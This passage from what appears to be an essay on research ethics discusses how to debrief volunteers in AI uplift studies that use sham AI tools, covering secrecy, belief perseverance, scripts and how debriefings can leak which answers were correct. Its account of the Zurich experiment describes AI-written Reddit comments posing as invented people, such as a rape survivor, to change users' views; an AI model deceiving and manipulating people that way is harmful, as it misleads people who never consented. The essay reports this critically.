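Later results are more encouraging. In 2009, a team led by John Edlund cut crosstalk to under 1% by combining a classroom session with a request in the laboratory. Edlund, Nichols and colleagues (2014), in *The Prevalence and Prevention of Crosstalk*, then tried the laboratory request alone at five universities. They found crosstalk at all five, and the request reduced it. But according to the 2017 paper, the request worked only at institutions that demanded more of their student volunteers.

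The 2017 paper covers Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Over one week, the researchers read 4,338 comments on three forums for its workers. The comments covered 278 studies, and for 87 of them (31%) someone had posted what looked like important details, such as a hypothesis or a manipulation. Of 36 researchers who answered questions about their own studies, none had done anything to prevent workers from sharing such details.

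The team then ran an experiment with 400 workers. Half received an ordinary debriefing, and the other half also read a request not to reveal the study to other workers until data collection ended. The researchers watched the forums for a week afterwards and found eight posts about the version without the request (4%) and none about the version with it. The difference was statistically significant, but one person could have written all eight posts. The experiment also missed private conversations, and workers had little reason to gossip about the study. They would be much more tempted to discuss a secret weapons study with fake AIs.

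Even an excellent rate of secrecy leaves a large chance that somebody talks. If each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, and each decides independently of the others, then:

P(at least one person tells) = 1 − pⁿ

If a study has 120 participants and each is 99% likely to keep quiet, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. If each is 95% likely to keep quiet, the chance is over 99%. To get the chance of any leak down to 5%, each person would have to be about 99.96% reliable. A study of 120 people is realistic, since the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants.

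The online experiment can't show anything close to that reliability. Finding no posts among 200 people is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.5% (the upper 95% limit by the standard approximation, 3 / 200, assuming each post would come from a different person). At that rate, a group of 120 people would have about an 84% chance of at least one leak.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because friends sign up together and one person talking can lead another to talk. If the 120 volunteers came in 30 groups of four, and each group had a 99% chance of keeping the secret together and otherwise leaked it together, the chance of any leak would fall to about 26%, but each leak would come from four people rather than one.

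If volunteers keep the secret 99% of the time, researchers should expect about 1.2 of the 120 to talk. The trial's data can survive that, since the people they tell may never take part. But if the secret is an answer that could help somebody build a weapon, even one leak may be unacceptable. Researchers can therefore reasonably ask for secrecy to protect a cover story for a few weeks, but they shouldn't reveal a dangerous answer and rely on volunteers to keep it secret. Confidentiality agreements may deter some people from talking, but they don't remove this problem.

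A reveal can also affect later studies. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, distinguish people who have experienced deception from those who have only heard about it, such as through a class or campus gossip. If hearsay alone makes people suspicious, a deceptive study can spoil a whole pool of volunteers, including people who never took part. They also quote the psychologist Larry Christensen's conclusion that people who have knowingly been through a manipulative experiment will try to resist manipulation in later ones. A laboratory that runs an uplift study for every new model should therefore keep its debriefed volunteers out of the next study that uses a sham.

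### Now, later or on publication

Telling each participant about the deception at the end of their own session is best for the participant. The researcher is in the room to see their reaction and answer questions, and nobody has to be traced later. Participants can also withdraw their data while they still remember what they did. The drawback is that early participants might tip off later ones.

Waiting until the last participant has finished protects the later sessions and, if the researchers act promptly, still meets the psychologists' deadline. But if sessions run steadily for eight weeks, the average volunteer believes the cover story for about four weeks, and the first believes it for all eight. During that time, someone who used the sham might repeat its mistakes in an exam or when advising a relative. Someone who used the working tool may talk freely about what she learned because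 she doesn't know it is sensitive, so delay isn't always the safer choice for security.

Researchers will also be unable to reach some people. If they lose touch with 12 of the 120 volunteers, spread evenly across the arms, four of those will be sham users, left with about 18 uncorrected wrong answers between them (4.5 each).

Delaying the debrief is also an ethical problem, because it extends the period in which a volunteer can't object, complain or withdraw. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* points out that nobody can consent to a deception in retrospect.

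Waiting for publication prolongs all these problems, and its scientific benefit is hard to see, since after the last session there are no future participants who could be warned about the deception. It also misses the psychologists' deadline, and some studies are never published, so their participants would never be told. Researchers who want to reuse expensive tasks on the next model can still debrief participants if they protect the questions and answers, most of which they would withhold anyway.

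Shortening the wait is probably the best solution for the invented study. If the researchers can run all 120 people over two weekends, they can hold the debriefings the following week and lose very little. They should book each person's debriefing before the first session and pay for the extra time, without withholding money the volunteer has already earned. At the end of each session, they can tell everyone the same thing: "There is more to explain about this study, and we'll do that on Thursday. Until then, please don't rely on or pass on anything from today's tasks." This is honest and doesn't reveal who had which tool.

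If recruitment will take months, it seems better to tell participants the truth immediately, ask them not to tell others, and accept that some will talk anyway. Researchers can then check whether later participants were more suspicious than earlier ones. Anyone who is visibly upset, or who says they plan to act on something the tool told them, should hear the truth immediately, whatever the schedule.

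### The Zurich experiment

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers shows how badly late disclosure can go. To test how persuasive AI-written comments are, they posted them for several months in 2024 and 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Users didn't know they were in a study or arguing with an AI. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor.

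In a public announcement on 26 April 2025, the forum's volunteer moderators said that the researchers had first contacted them in March, after the comments had been posted, as a disclosure step in the approved study. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. So most users learned about the experiment from angry moderators, while the researchers remained anonymous.

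The university's position shifted. In the reply that the moderators published, it said it had formally warned the lead researcher, but it also called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later told reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish and that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly in future. It also said the committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. That advice wasn't binding.

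The delay was only one of several causes of the anger, since these users, like the students in the phishing experiment, had never agreed to take part. But because the researchers disclosed late, other people told the story first, and the researchers had no established relationship with the users through which to respond. A team that plans to tell participants after the last session needs a finished script and working contact details before the first session, in case somebody else discovers the deception partway through.

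### Publication as a second debriefing

Researchers should send participants a plain summary shortly before publication, with the name of someone who can answer questions. Participants will read the paper, or at least the news coverage. Those the researchers couldn't reach for a debriefing may be getting their first honest account of the study. The others will compare it with what they heard at the debriefing, and any difference will look like another deception.

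A participant also learns more from the paper than other readers do, because she remembers some of the questions and some of what her tool told her, and she may know which arm she was in. If the paper reports that all 40 people in the working arm got the third question right, without saying what the question was, anyone from that arm learns that her answer was correct, which the researchers had refused to confirm in person.

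The usual remedy is tiered reporting, in which researchers publish one version for everybody and give the sensitive details only to readers they trust. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, build this into a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. The public report should then include a statement from that party, so that readers know someone outside the company has seen the details.

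STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers put to a model directly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that STREAM excludes trials with human participants, though McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix to STREAM. Researchers can borrow STREAM's checklist, but several items that are reasonable for a benchmark become riskier when some readers took part in the study.

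| Detail to report | What a participant could infer | Safer public version |
|---|---|---|
| An example question with a response | Whether her own answer to that question was right | A question of the same type that nobody in the study saw |
| Results for each question in each arm | Whether her tool's answer was probably right | Totals across all the questions |
| The scoring guide | What a correct answer had to contain | A description of how experts wrote and checked the guide, with the guide itself going to the third party |
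| Conversations with the tool | Which of several remembered answers earned marks, if scores appear alongside | The number and length of conversations, with the text going to the third party |

STREAM's checklist includes the first three of these in some form. The conversations are a particular problem for trials. The 2026 guidelines point out that when a model is available only through a company's servers, reproducing a result depends on logs, prompts and other records. They also cite evidence that only about a third of reanalyses in the social and behavioural sciences closely match the original results. Locking the logs away therefore makes it harder for outside researchers to check the work. Giving a third party enough access to rerun the analysis, rather than just a summary to approve, would make up for part of what the public version leaves out.

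Preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, can expose a study's cover story. A volunteer who searched for the team's names could find a public registration titled "Effect of AI on weapons planning". Researchers can file the plan under an embargo and make it public after the debriefings, as long as someone first removes the questions and answers.

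Before publication, the security adviser should compare the draft with the records of one participant from each arm and look for anything those participants could now work out. The adviser should check the supplementary files, the press release and any slides the same way, because a detail the authors removed from the paper can easily remain in a chart.

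## Correcting false beliefs about the task and the tool

People can learn that the evidence for a belief was false, accept this, and still hold the belief. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. It matters particularly after a sham-tool study, because participants can leave with false beliefs about the tool, its answers, AI in general and themselves.

### What participants may wrongly believe

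In the invented study, the 40 participants given the sham assistant may leave thinking that it worked. If so, they will probably also believe its answers, most of which were wrong. Participants who noticed that the session was going badly may have blamed themselves instead of the tool, and decided that they asked poor questions or are bad at biology.

Users of the working tool can make the opposite mistake and credit themselves with what the assistant did. People in the internet group, who never used the assistant, may think they did badly because they were denied a useful product.

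Anyone who used an assistant may also draw conclusions about AI in general, despite having seen too little of it to judge. A user of the sham tool could decide that AI is useless and dismiss warnings about it. A user of the working tool, which was usually right, could start trusting AI on questions about her health.

### Why "it was false" may not be enough

The classic evidence on belief perseverance comes from Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. In two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, the researchers told students that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained thoroughly that they had chosen this feedback in advance and at random. Students still tended to judge their own ability in line with the fake result. In the second experiment, observers who watched the task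 and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the other students' abilities.

This was an "outcome" debriefing, which tells people only that the result was fake. In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, which added an explicit discussion of how such impressions persist. The process debriefing generally removed students' false beliefs about themselves.

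One likely reason for perseverance is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they get it. A student who hears that she did well might remember that friends always ask her for advice. When she learns the result was fake, that memory is still true and still seems to show that she is perceptive.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and asked some of them to explain the link in writing. Participants' beliefs about firefighters persisted after they learned that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that explaining the link helped to preserve those beliefs. Participants in uplift studies often do something similar when they write up and justify an answer, so a sham tool's mistakes may be harder to correct in someone who has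 argued for them in writing than in someone who has only read them.

According to Greenspan and Loftus, Cathy McFarland and colleagues (2007) later tried to improve on the standard outcome debriefing by explaining to participants how the false feedback worked. Greenspan and Loftus report that revisions of this kind tend to remove the feedback's effects better than the standard version does. For a sham tool, the equivalent would be to show participants how the researchers made it look real.

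### Naming the falsehood

The two experiments by Greenspan and Loftus give the clearest evidence on what a debriefing has to contain. Participants watched a video of a theft and then answered questions, some of which contained a false detail. One question described a woman's grey jacket as red, and another implied that the thief took a camera when he had taken a wallet.

The first experiment had a final sample of 373 students. A research assistant read a typical debriefing to everyone who had been misled, telling them that the study had contained misinformation and why. About five days later, 75% of those who had initially accepted the false jacket colour chose it again, and 63% of those who had accepted the camera chose the camera again.

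The second experiment, conducted online, randomly assigned 439 students to no debriefing, a typical debriefing or an enhanced one. The enhanced version explained how memory errors happen and why they matter, and assured students that such errors are normal. It also identified the false detail about the stolen item, but not the other one, about the jacket. The table gives the share of misled students who accepted a false detail at first and chose it again about eight days later.

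| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen item (named only in the enhanced version) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket colour (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

Greenspan and Loftus also compared misled students with students who had never seen the false details. They used phi, which measures the association between two yes-or-no variables (0 means none and 1 means perfect). For the stolen item, phi was 0.38 with no debriefing, 0.31 after the typical one and 0.04 after the enhanced one, which is close to no lasting effect. For the jacket, the values were 0.19, 0.17 and 0.17, in the same order.

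So a good general explanation did almost nothing to correct the false belief it didn't mention. Process debriefing succeeded in 1975, but those participants knew exactly which belief was in question, namely how good they were at the task. Explaining how beliefs persist probably helps most when people know which belief the explanation applies to.

Naming the falsehood may not be enough by itself either. Greenspan and Loftus didn't test a typical debriefing that named it, and they note earlier studies in which naming didn't always help. They also named only one detail, chosen at random, so the camera may have been easier to correct than the jacket.

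Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found a similar weakness in standard debriefings about politics. In one of their experiments, misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with neutral content. Among people who read a standard debriefing after the misinformation and before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than with neutral content. The debriefing may have helped, but the 5.9-point difference between people who read it and people who didn't wasn't statistically significant.

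Standard debriefings worked more consistently on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Clayton and colleagues attributed this to how strongly people already feel about a subject. A sham tool's technical mistakes are probably more like these myths, since few people have a personal stake in them. Beliefs about AI, or about one's own intelligence, may be harder to change.

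The team then tested a stronger procedure in two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people. Immediately after the researchers measured their beliefs, participants read a full fact-check of the false content. They also had to tick a statement that began "I affirm that I know I was exposed to false information" and went on to correct the specific claim. Accuracy rose by more than two points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

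That is a very large effect, but some of it may be compliance, because people had just ticked a statement giving the correct answer. Clayton and colleagues say future research should test whether the change was sincere and lasting. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the fact-check from that of ticking the box. Early timing alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because a previous study that only moved the debriefing earlier found no improvement in the full sample.

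### How long corrections last

Specific corrections can last for months. In *Fool Me Twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) followed up with people who had read invented news stories before Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. In the original debriefing, participants saw each invented story again with the word "FALSE" in front of it. Six months later, 14% of the 630 returning participants reported remembering the events in one of these stories, down from 24% in the first study. Among 474 new recruits who had never seen that story, the figure was 21%.

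The new recruits are a useful comparison because a debriefing should leave people no worse off than if they had never taken part. This one met that standard, although the difference between the groups was small (Cramér's V = 0.09). The returning participants had also volunteered for further surveys right after learning that the researchers had deceived them, so people who were angry about the deception may be missing from that group.

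The correction was quite narrow. Half of the returning participants saw a version of the story that accused the opposite campaign. Among those whose politics this version suited, 23% reported remembering it, compared with 13% of those who saw the original version again and whose politics it suited. Some suspicion did spread to other stories. Returning participants were less likely to fall for a new fake story (9% against 16%), but they were also less likely to remember a true story about the Pope (15% against 25%). After a sham-tool study, general suspicion could similarly turn into the false belief that no AI can be trusted with anything.

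*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) found similar results after one week. Its 1,547 participants read invented COVID-19 stories and then received a correction of each one, with true information on the same topic. Their average rating of the stories' truthfulness fell from 28.9 to 20.6 out of 100, or about 0.31 standard deviations. Belief in one story, about a contact-tracing app, was harder to correct. Even after a second debriefing, 11.5% of people said they both remembered and believed it. The researchers debriefed everyone so that no one would leave with false health information. The study therefore had no undebriefed comparison group, and the passage of time may account for part of the improvement.

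The most encouraging result comes from Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*. They used details from a relative to persuade many of their 123 participants that they had got lost in a shopping centre at about age five. Before the debriefing, 13.8% said they remembered this and another 52% believed it had happened without remembering it. An interviewer then slowly explained the deception on a video call, and added that people can remember things they don't believe happened. Belief fell to 6.8% immediately afterwards, and three days later it was 8% among the 101 people who replied.

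Memory faded more slowly, dropping only to 11% immediately and to 6% three days later. Most people who still remembered the event no longer believed it had happened. A debriefing after an uplift study can reasonably aim for the same result, where participants remember what the tool told them but stop treating it as something they know.

*Best Practices for Ethical Conduct of Misinformation Research*, a review of published studies, found that fewer than 30% of misinformation papers reported any debriefing and almost none assessed whether the debriefing worked.

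### Sham AI and placebo pills

Experiments outside security research show that the initial belief in a sham AI tool can be strong. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Thomas Kosch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles in two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. They told participants that an adaptive AI would support them in some conditions, but no AI ever did. People who believed they had AI support expected to perform better, and using the sham tool didn't change their minds.

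Agnes Kloft and colleagues (2024) told people that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance on a task involving letters, but again there was no AI. Participants expected to do well whichever description they heard, and a replication confirmed that the negative description didn't lower their expectations. The paper's title, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, reflects this confidence.

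These experiments examine what people believe before anyone tells them the truth, so they don't show whether a debriefing works. They suggest that "your assistant wasn't very good" is too weak a correction, because people can hear an unflattering description of an AI and still expect it to help them. It is probably better to tell participants plainly that the researchers built a sham. The experiments are also an imperfect comparison for a sham chatbot, because a pretend interface that changes nothing can't teach anyone a wrong answer, as a chatbot could.

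Medicine has more experience of telling people that their treatment wasn't real, though researchers don't always do it. In a 2002 postal survey, Zelda Di Blasi and colleagues found that many investigators did not tell trial participants in the placebo group that they had received a placebo. For *Reactions to treatment debriefing among the participants of a placebo controlled trial* (2005), Di Blasi and colleagues questioned 42 people from a trial of steroid treatment for heel pain, and 83% wanted to know which treatment they had received. Their reactions to finding out were generally positive, even among people who had improved on the placebo.

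The group in the heel-pain study was small, and its members knew from the start that they might get a placebo. The volunteers in the invented study had no such warning, so they have more reason to feel tricked. The heel-pain study supports telling people which arm they were in, but it is weak evidence about how people given a sham tool will react.

### What researchers can safely name

The best-supported way to correct a false belief is to name it, say that it is false and give the correct information. Doing this for the sham tool's answers may be unsafe, because participants who were told which answers were wrong would learn by elimination which were right.

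Researchers can still name most of the other false beliefs, including those about the study's purpose and the shams. They can also tell participants that the session doesn't measure their ability or show how good AI is. The evidence for explicit correction applies reasonably well to all of these beliefs, and a process explanation should especially help with beliefs about ability.

Researchers can give only a general warning about the answers themselves, and they shouldn't expect much from it. If the sham users believed all 180 wrong answers, and kept them at the same rate as people kept the unnamed false detail after the enhanced debriefing (74%), they would still believe about 133 of them for at least a week. The true number could be quite different, since a technical answer isn't much like the colour of a jacket, but a researcher who gives only a general warning should not report that the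 debriefing removed the sham's errors.

The volunteers came to help with research and didn't agree to be misinformed, and some of the wrong answers could matter in an ordinary biology course. Some reviewers may still not mind, since a mistaken belief about weapons could make a person less dangerous. Researchers can reduce the problem before the study starts by choosing questions whose wrong answers are unlikely to affect anyone's daily life and, where the design allows it, by having the sham tool give vague or incomplete replies instead of confident falsehoods.

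A debriefing about fake news normally encourages people to look up the facts. Here that advice would lead 120 people to search for the answers that the researchers are trying not to confirm. It seems better to ask everyone not to rely on or share anything from the session.

### A script for the invented study

The script below assumes the board has approved telling people which group they were in. If it hasn't, the researcher should replace the sentence in square brackets with "We aren't telling anyone which assistant they used."

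> Before you go, I need to correct some things we told you. You can interrupt me at any time. We said we were testing a study assistant. That was untrue. We were measuring whether AI helps people with weapons planning, and we hid this because people might work differently if they knew. We randomly assigned people to use a working AI assistant, a sham that looked the same but lacked the ability we were testing, or only the internet. [You used the working assistant / the sham / only the internet.] Because the assignment was random, your group doesn't reflect anything about you. You also can't judge your ability from today's session, because there were only five questions and what people wrote depended a lot on what we gave them to work with. You may still catch yourself thinking that you did well or badly because of the kind of person you are. This is common, because we all look for reasons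 when something goes well or badly, and we can keep believing them after we learn that the result meant very little. If it happens, you can remind yourself that we decided what you had to work with. Nobody can judge how good AI is in general from five questions that we picked, either. Both assistants made mistakes. We aren't telling anyone in any group which answers were right or wrong, because some of that information could help someone cause harm. We ask that you not rely on anything from today's tasks or pass it on, even if it seemed convincing. You can ask me about any of this, and you can withdraw your data now that you know what the study was for.

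Researchers should avoid giving the tools' success rates or calling the sham "the one that got everything wrong", because they can correct what participants believe about the study or themselves without doing either. The script's statement that "both assistants made mistakes" is true in this study, but it would be false if the working tool had answered everything correctly, so each team has to check the script against its own results.

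A short demonstration could help people who doubt the script. The researcher could show how the sham tool produces its reply to a harmless question that wasn't used in the study, such as one about planning a holiday. This follows the behind-the-scenes approach, but nobody appears to have tested it with a sham AI.

A full explanation is worth keeping even if it is long. In the second experiment by Greenspan and Loftus, participants reported paying as much attention to the enhanced debriefing as to the shorter ones and learning more from it. The web pages also kept participants on each part for several seconds so they couldn't click straight through. A researcher speaking in person can pause after each paragraph instead.

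If researchers also want a signed or ticked acknowledgement, they should give every participant the same one: "I understand that the researchers gave me false information about the purpose of this study." If they gave only sham users a form stating that their answers were false, they would be grading those answers.

### Checking whether it worked

Asking participants whether they understand is a poor way to test whether a debriefing has corrected their false beliefs. In the same experiment, participants rated how well the debriefing explained what really happened. The typical and enhanced versions both averaged 4.4 out of 5, even though the typical version left most of the initial false beliefs in place.

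Three questions would give the researcher more to go on:

1. "In your own words, what was this study really about, and what did we tell you that wasn't true?" A good answer mentions weapons planning, the false purpose and the sham assistants.
2. "How good do you think you are at this sort of task compared with other people, and what are you basing that on?" The rating can be high or low, but the reason shouldn't be how the session went.
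3. "Without telling me what it was, do you remember an answer from today, and has anything I've said shown you whether it was right?" Remembering an answer is fine. The second part of the reply should be no.

The third question uses the distinction between memory and belief from the shopping-centre study. It covers only what the researcher has said, because a biology student may know an answer from her course and shouldn't have to pretend she doesn't. The researcher should respond the same way to any answer, since a smile or a hesitation could reveal whether the student was right.

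When someone gives a worrying reply, it helps to ask why before explaining again. Greene and colleagues asked people who still believed in the shopping-centre event why they did. Four of the eight thought their relative was mistaken, and none said the researcher was lying. A volunteer who distrusts the researcher may need the demonstration, and one who thinks she failed because she is slow needs to hear the part about ability again, but neither needs to know which answers were right.

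Researchers should ask the second and third questions again about a week later, because a correct answer during the debriefing may only repeat what the participant has just heard. Greene and colleagues had a senior investigator send their follow-up so that participants wouldn't give polite answers to an interviewer they had come to like. An uplift team could do the same. The message should not quote any of the tasks, because quoting them would refresh participants' memory of them.

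The follow-up can also show whether the debriefing worked for the group as a whole. Because the researchers assigned people at random, sham users and users of the working tool should rate their own ability about equally on average once the false beliefs have gone. If sham users average 4 out of 10 and the others average 6, the study has probably had a lasting effect on how people see their own ability. With 40 people in each group, this comparison would reliably detect only a fairly large gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so similar averages wouldn't prove that everyone had recovered. But the comparison takes little work because nobody has to grade answers.

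## How a debriefing can confirm which AI outputs were correct

Anyone who used an assistant in the invented study leaves without knowing how good its answers were. Answers that an expert had checked would be much more useful to someone planning harm, because checking can be slow, expensive or dangerous, and may attract attention. The researchers have already checked the answers to score the study, and they can easily reveal the results by accident in a single sentence of the debriefing.

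Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, describes how this works. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false (a 75% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1). For a volunteer who remembers an answer and then hears a statement from the researcher:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | answer right) / P(statement | answer wrong)

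The bar means "given that". If the researcher was equally likely to make the statement whether the answer was right or wrong, the fraction is 1, and the volunteer has learned nothing about her answer. If the researcher was more likely to make it when the answer was right, she should become more confident. A nod, a payment, a silence or a statement that doesn't mention the answer should also change her confidence if it is more likely in one case than in the other.

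### What each level of disclosure reveals

How much a volunteer can work out about which answers were correct depends on what she knows about the tools. Suppose she copied her assistant's answers and knows that the working model is right 70% of the time and the sham 10%. Suppose also that each AI user was equally likely to get either tool, and that within each arm, each answer is right or wrong independently of the others.

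Before the debriefing, a volunteer who has never suspected a sham trusts each answer at 70%. If she then learns only that half the assistants were shams, she has to average over the two possibilities:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

Anyone trying to use the answers would probably need several of them to be right at once, so the chance that all five are right matters too. For the working model it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For a volunteer who knows only that half the assistants were shams, it is:

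0.5 × 0.7⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.08

| What the volunteer knows | Trust in one answer | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about shams | 70% | 17% |
| Half the assistants were shams (study level) | 40% | 8% |
| Her own assistant worked (arm level) | 70% | 17% |
| Her own assistant was a sham (arm level) | 10% | 0.001% |
| The mark for each answer (item level) | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% |

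Study-level disclosure leaves the answers less useful than they were under the cover story, so telling the truth at this level also helps security.

Arm-level disclosure is harder to decide on. It returns a working-model user's confidence in her answers to its starting level of 70%, when the researchers could have left it at 40%. It lowers a sham user's confidence to 10%, which is about right for her answers. If the board withholds the arm, 140 right answers stay in doubt, but the sham users still have 40% confidence in 180 wrong ones. Withholding seems reasonable if the right answers together would be a real help to an attacker. For milder questions, the sham users' claim to know what they were given probably matters more.

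Telling a volunteer whether each AI answer was correct removes all doubt about which ones were right. Five answers can be right or wrong in 32 combinations, and she learns which combination she has. Learning that an answer was wrong can help an attacker as much as learning that one was right. Someone with four right answers and one wrong one would otherwise have to recheck all five, but after the debriefing has to recheck only the wrong one.

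Even a comment on a single harmless answer changes how much a volunteer can trust the others, because all five came from the same tool. Suppose she has heard only the study-level facts, and the researcher then confirms one of her answers. A right answer is seven times as likely to have come from the working model as from the sham, so she can be 87.5% sure that she had the working model. Her trust in each of the other four answers rises from 40% to 62.5%. If the researcher instead tells her the answer was wrong, her trust in the others falls to 25%.

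These figures describe what a careful person could infer, which a security decision has to allow for. Real volunteers won't do these calculations, and many will keep their earlier beliefs. Some of the assumptions may also be too optimistic. Errors may cluster, because a model that misunderstands one topic will probably get several related questions wrong. In the extreme case, the working model gets a volunteer's questions either all right or all wrong, and the chance that it gets all of them right is 70% rather than 17%. A volunteer wouldn't normally know the tools' success rates, but she could take them from the averages in a published paper, or estimate the working model's rate from public test results if the debriefing names the model.

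### Leaks that are easy to miss

A sham that is reliably wrong can be very informative. Suppose it gives the wrong answer 90% of the time to a question with only two possible answers. A volunteer who learns that she had the sham can reverse its answer and be right 90% of the time, which makes her better informed than someone who had the working model. If all five questions were like this, she would have a 59% chance of getting them all right (0.9⁵), compared with 17% for a user of the working model.

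This problem shrinks quickly as the number of possible answers grows. With four options, a participant who rejects the sham's answer and guesses among the other three has a 30% chance of being right, compared with 25% from guessing among all four. Researchers can avoid two-way questions, or build a sham that is right half the time on them, so that neither its answer nor the opposite is more likely to be correct.

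Paying a bonus for correct answers gives participants information about their scores. To encourage effort, researchers might pay a bonus to anyone who gets at least three out of five answers right. About 84% of participants with the working model would earn it, compared with fewer than 1% of those with the sham. A participant who has heard only the study-level facts and then receives the bonus can be 99% sure that her tool worked. She should be about 76% confident in each of her answers, which is more confident than she should be if the researchers had only told her which tool she had.

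Paying everyone the same amount keeps the payment from revealing who answered correctly. If the researchers need an incentive, they could hold a prize draw with one winner, in which each right answer earns a ticket. The winner learns something, but the other 119 people learn almost nothing from losing. Praise is harder to control than money, because a researcher who tells one volunteer "you did really well" and another "thanks for coming" has roughly told both how they scored.

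Participants can also learn from each other. Suppose two friends who used assistants know only that half the tools were shams, and discover that they got the same answer to an open question. Before comparing answers, each thinks hers has a 40% chance of being right. The chance that both are right is 0.4², or 16%. The chance that both are wrong is 36%, but if two wrong answers match only one time in ten, they'll agree on a wrong answer 3.6% of the time. Once they know they agree, the chance that their answer is right is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.036), or about 82%.

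That figure assumes that the two tools make their mistakes independently. If the working model or a scripted sham gives everyone the same wrong answer, matching answers are much weaker evidence of correctness. Researchers can't rely on such shared errors, though, so they should ask participants not to pass on anything from the session, even to each other.

Well-meaning researchers are most likely to leak information by correcting only the harmless errors. Suppose they decide that two of the five questions are safe to discuss, and tell each volunteer about any mistakes she made on those two. A volunteer who hears no correction knows that both answers were right. The working model gets both right 49% of the time and the sham only 1% of the time, so she can be 98% sure that she had the working model. She should now put the chance that each of her three sensitive answers is right at about 69%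 instead of 40%, although nobody has mentioned them.

Handing back notes can also confirm which AI outputs were correct. If the researchers return all but one of a volunteer's pages, she will assume that something on the missing page was worth keeping.

### A rule for what researchers say

All these leaks occur because something researchers say or do in the debriefing depends on whether an output was right, so the remedy is to remove that dependence. A practical test is whether someone who had never seen the answer key or the scores could have written and delivered the script.

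A debriefing can confirm which answers were correct even if every participant hears the same script. If the researchers read out the correct answers to all 120 volunteers, anyone whose answer matched would learn that it was right. This script fails the practical test because nobody could have written it without the answer key.

The script in the previous section mostly passes, but "Both assistants made mistakes" does not quite pass, because the researchers could only write it after seeing the results. It reveals almost nothing in the invented study, where 60 of the working model's 200 answers were wrong. It could matter more in a study with a handful of participants, where "Any AI tool can make mistakes" would be safer.

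Arm-level disclosure also breaks the strict version of the rule, because a volunteer with a right answer is more likely to be told that her tool worked. In the invented study, she is 3.5 times as likely to be told this as a volunteer with a wrong answer. The board can still allow this disclosure as a deliberate exception, because it raises a volunteer's trust only to the level of the tool's average accuracy and doesn't tell her which of her answers to keep.

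The easiest way to follow the rule is to choose a debriefer who doesn't know the answers. Uplift studies often already keep scorers from knowing which participants had the AI, and researchers can likewise keep debriefers from knowing the scores. A debriefer who doesn't know whether an answer was right can't reveal it through a facial expression. The debriefer should preferably not be an expert in the subject either, because an expert may recognise a good answer without seeing the answer key.

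### When a wrong answer could injure someone

The rule is hardest to follow when an error is dangerous in everyday life. If a volunteer wrongly believes that a household product is safe to handle, following the rule strictly would mean letting them go home still believing it.

Researchers can deal with part of the problem by giving everyone, including the internet arm, a general safety warning: "Please don't handle, mix, eat or drink anything because of what you read today. Follow the label on the product, or ask a pharmacist." They would give this warning whether or not anybody's answers were wrong, so it doesn't confirm that any answer was correct. But the experiments by Greenspan and Loftus suggest that a general explanation does little to correct a false belief it doesn't name. A general warning might still stop people from acting on a false belief they still hold, but there is no good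 evidence that it would, and researchers shouldn't rely on it if someone could be seriously hurt.

Choosing questions carefully before the study should prevent most of these cases. If the researchers need a question whose wrong answer could injure someone at home, they can prepare a plain safety fact, of the kind printed on a label, and read it to everyone. This tells participants whether they got that point right, so the security adviser should agree beforehand that the point is harmless.

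A volunteer may still unexpectedly mention that she plans to try something at home. Whether the plan sounds sensible or foolish, the debriefer should ask her not to and refer the matter to a colleague who has the answer key, so that the referral reveals nothing. If the colleague finds a real risk of injury, he should correct the error, even though this breaks the rule. This does fairly little harm, because learning that one answer was wrong makes a volunteer who doesn't know which study arm she was in less confident in the rest. He should check only the answer in question, so that he can truthfully tell her, "I haven't checked your other answers."

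### The Nth Country Experiment

The closest precedent for withholding this kind of verdict is probably the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. The "Nth country" was whichever country might next acquire nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the laboratory asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in the spring of 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966, and the other two finished their draft report that December.

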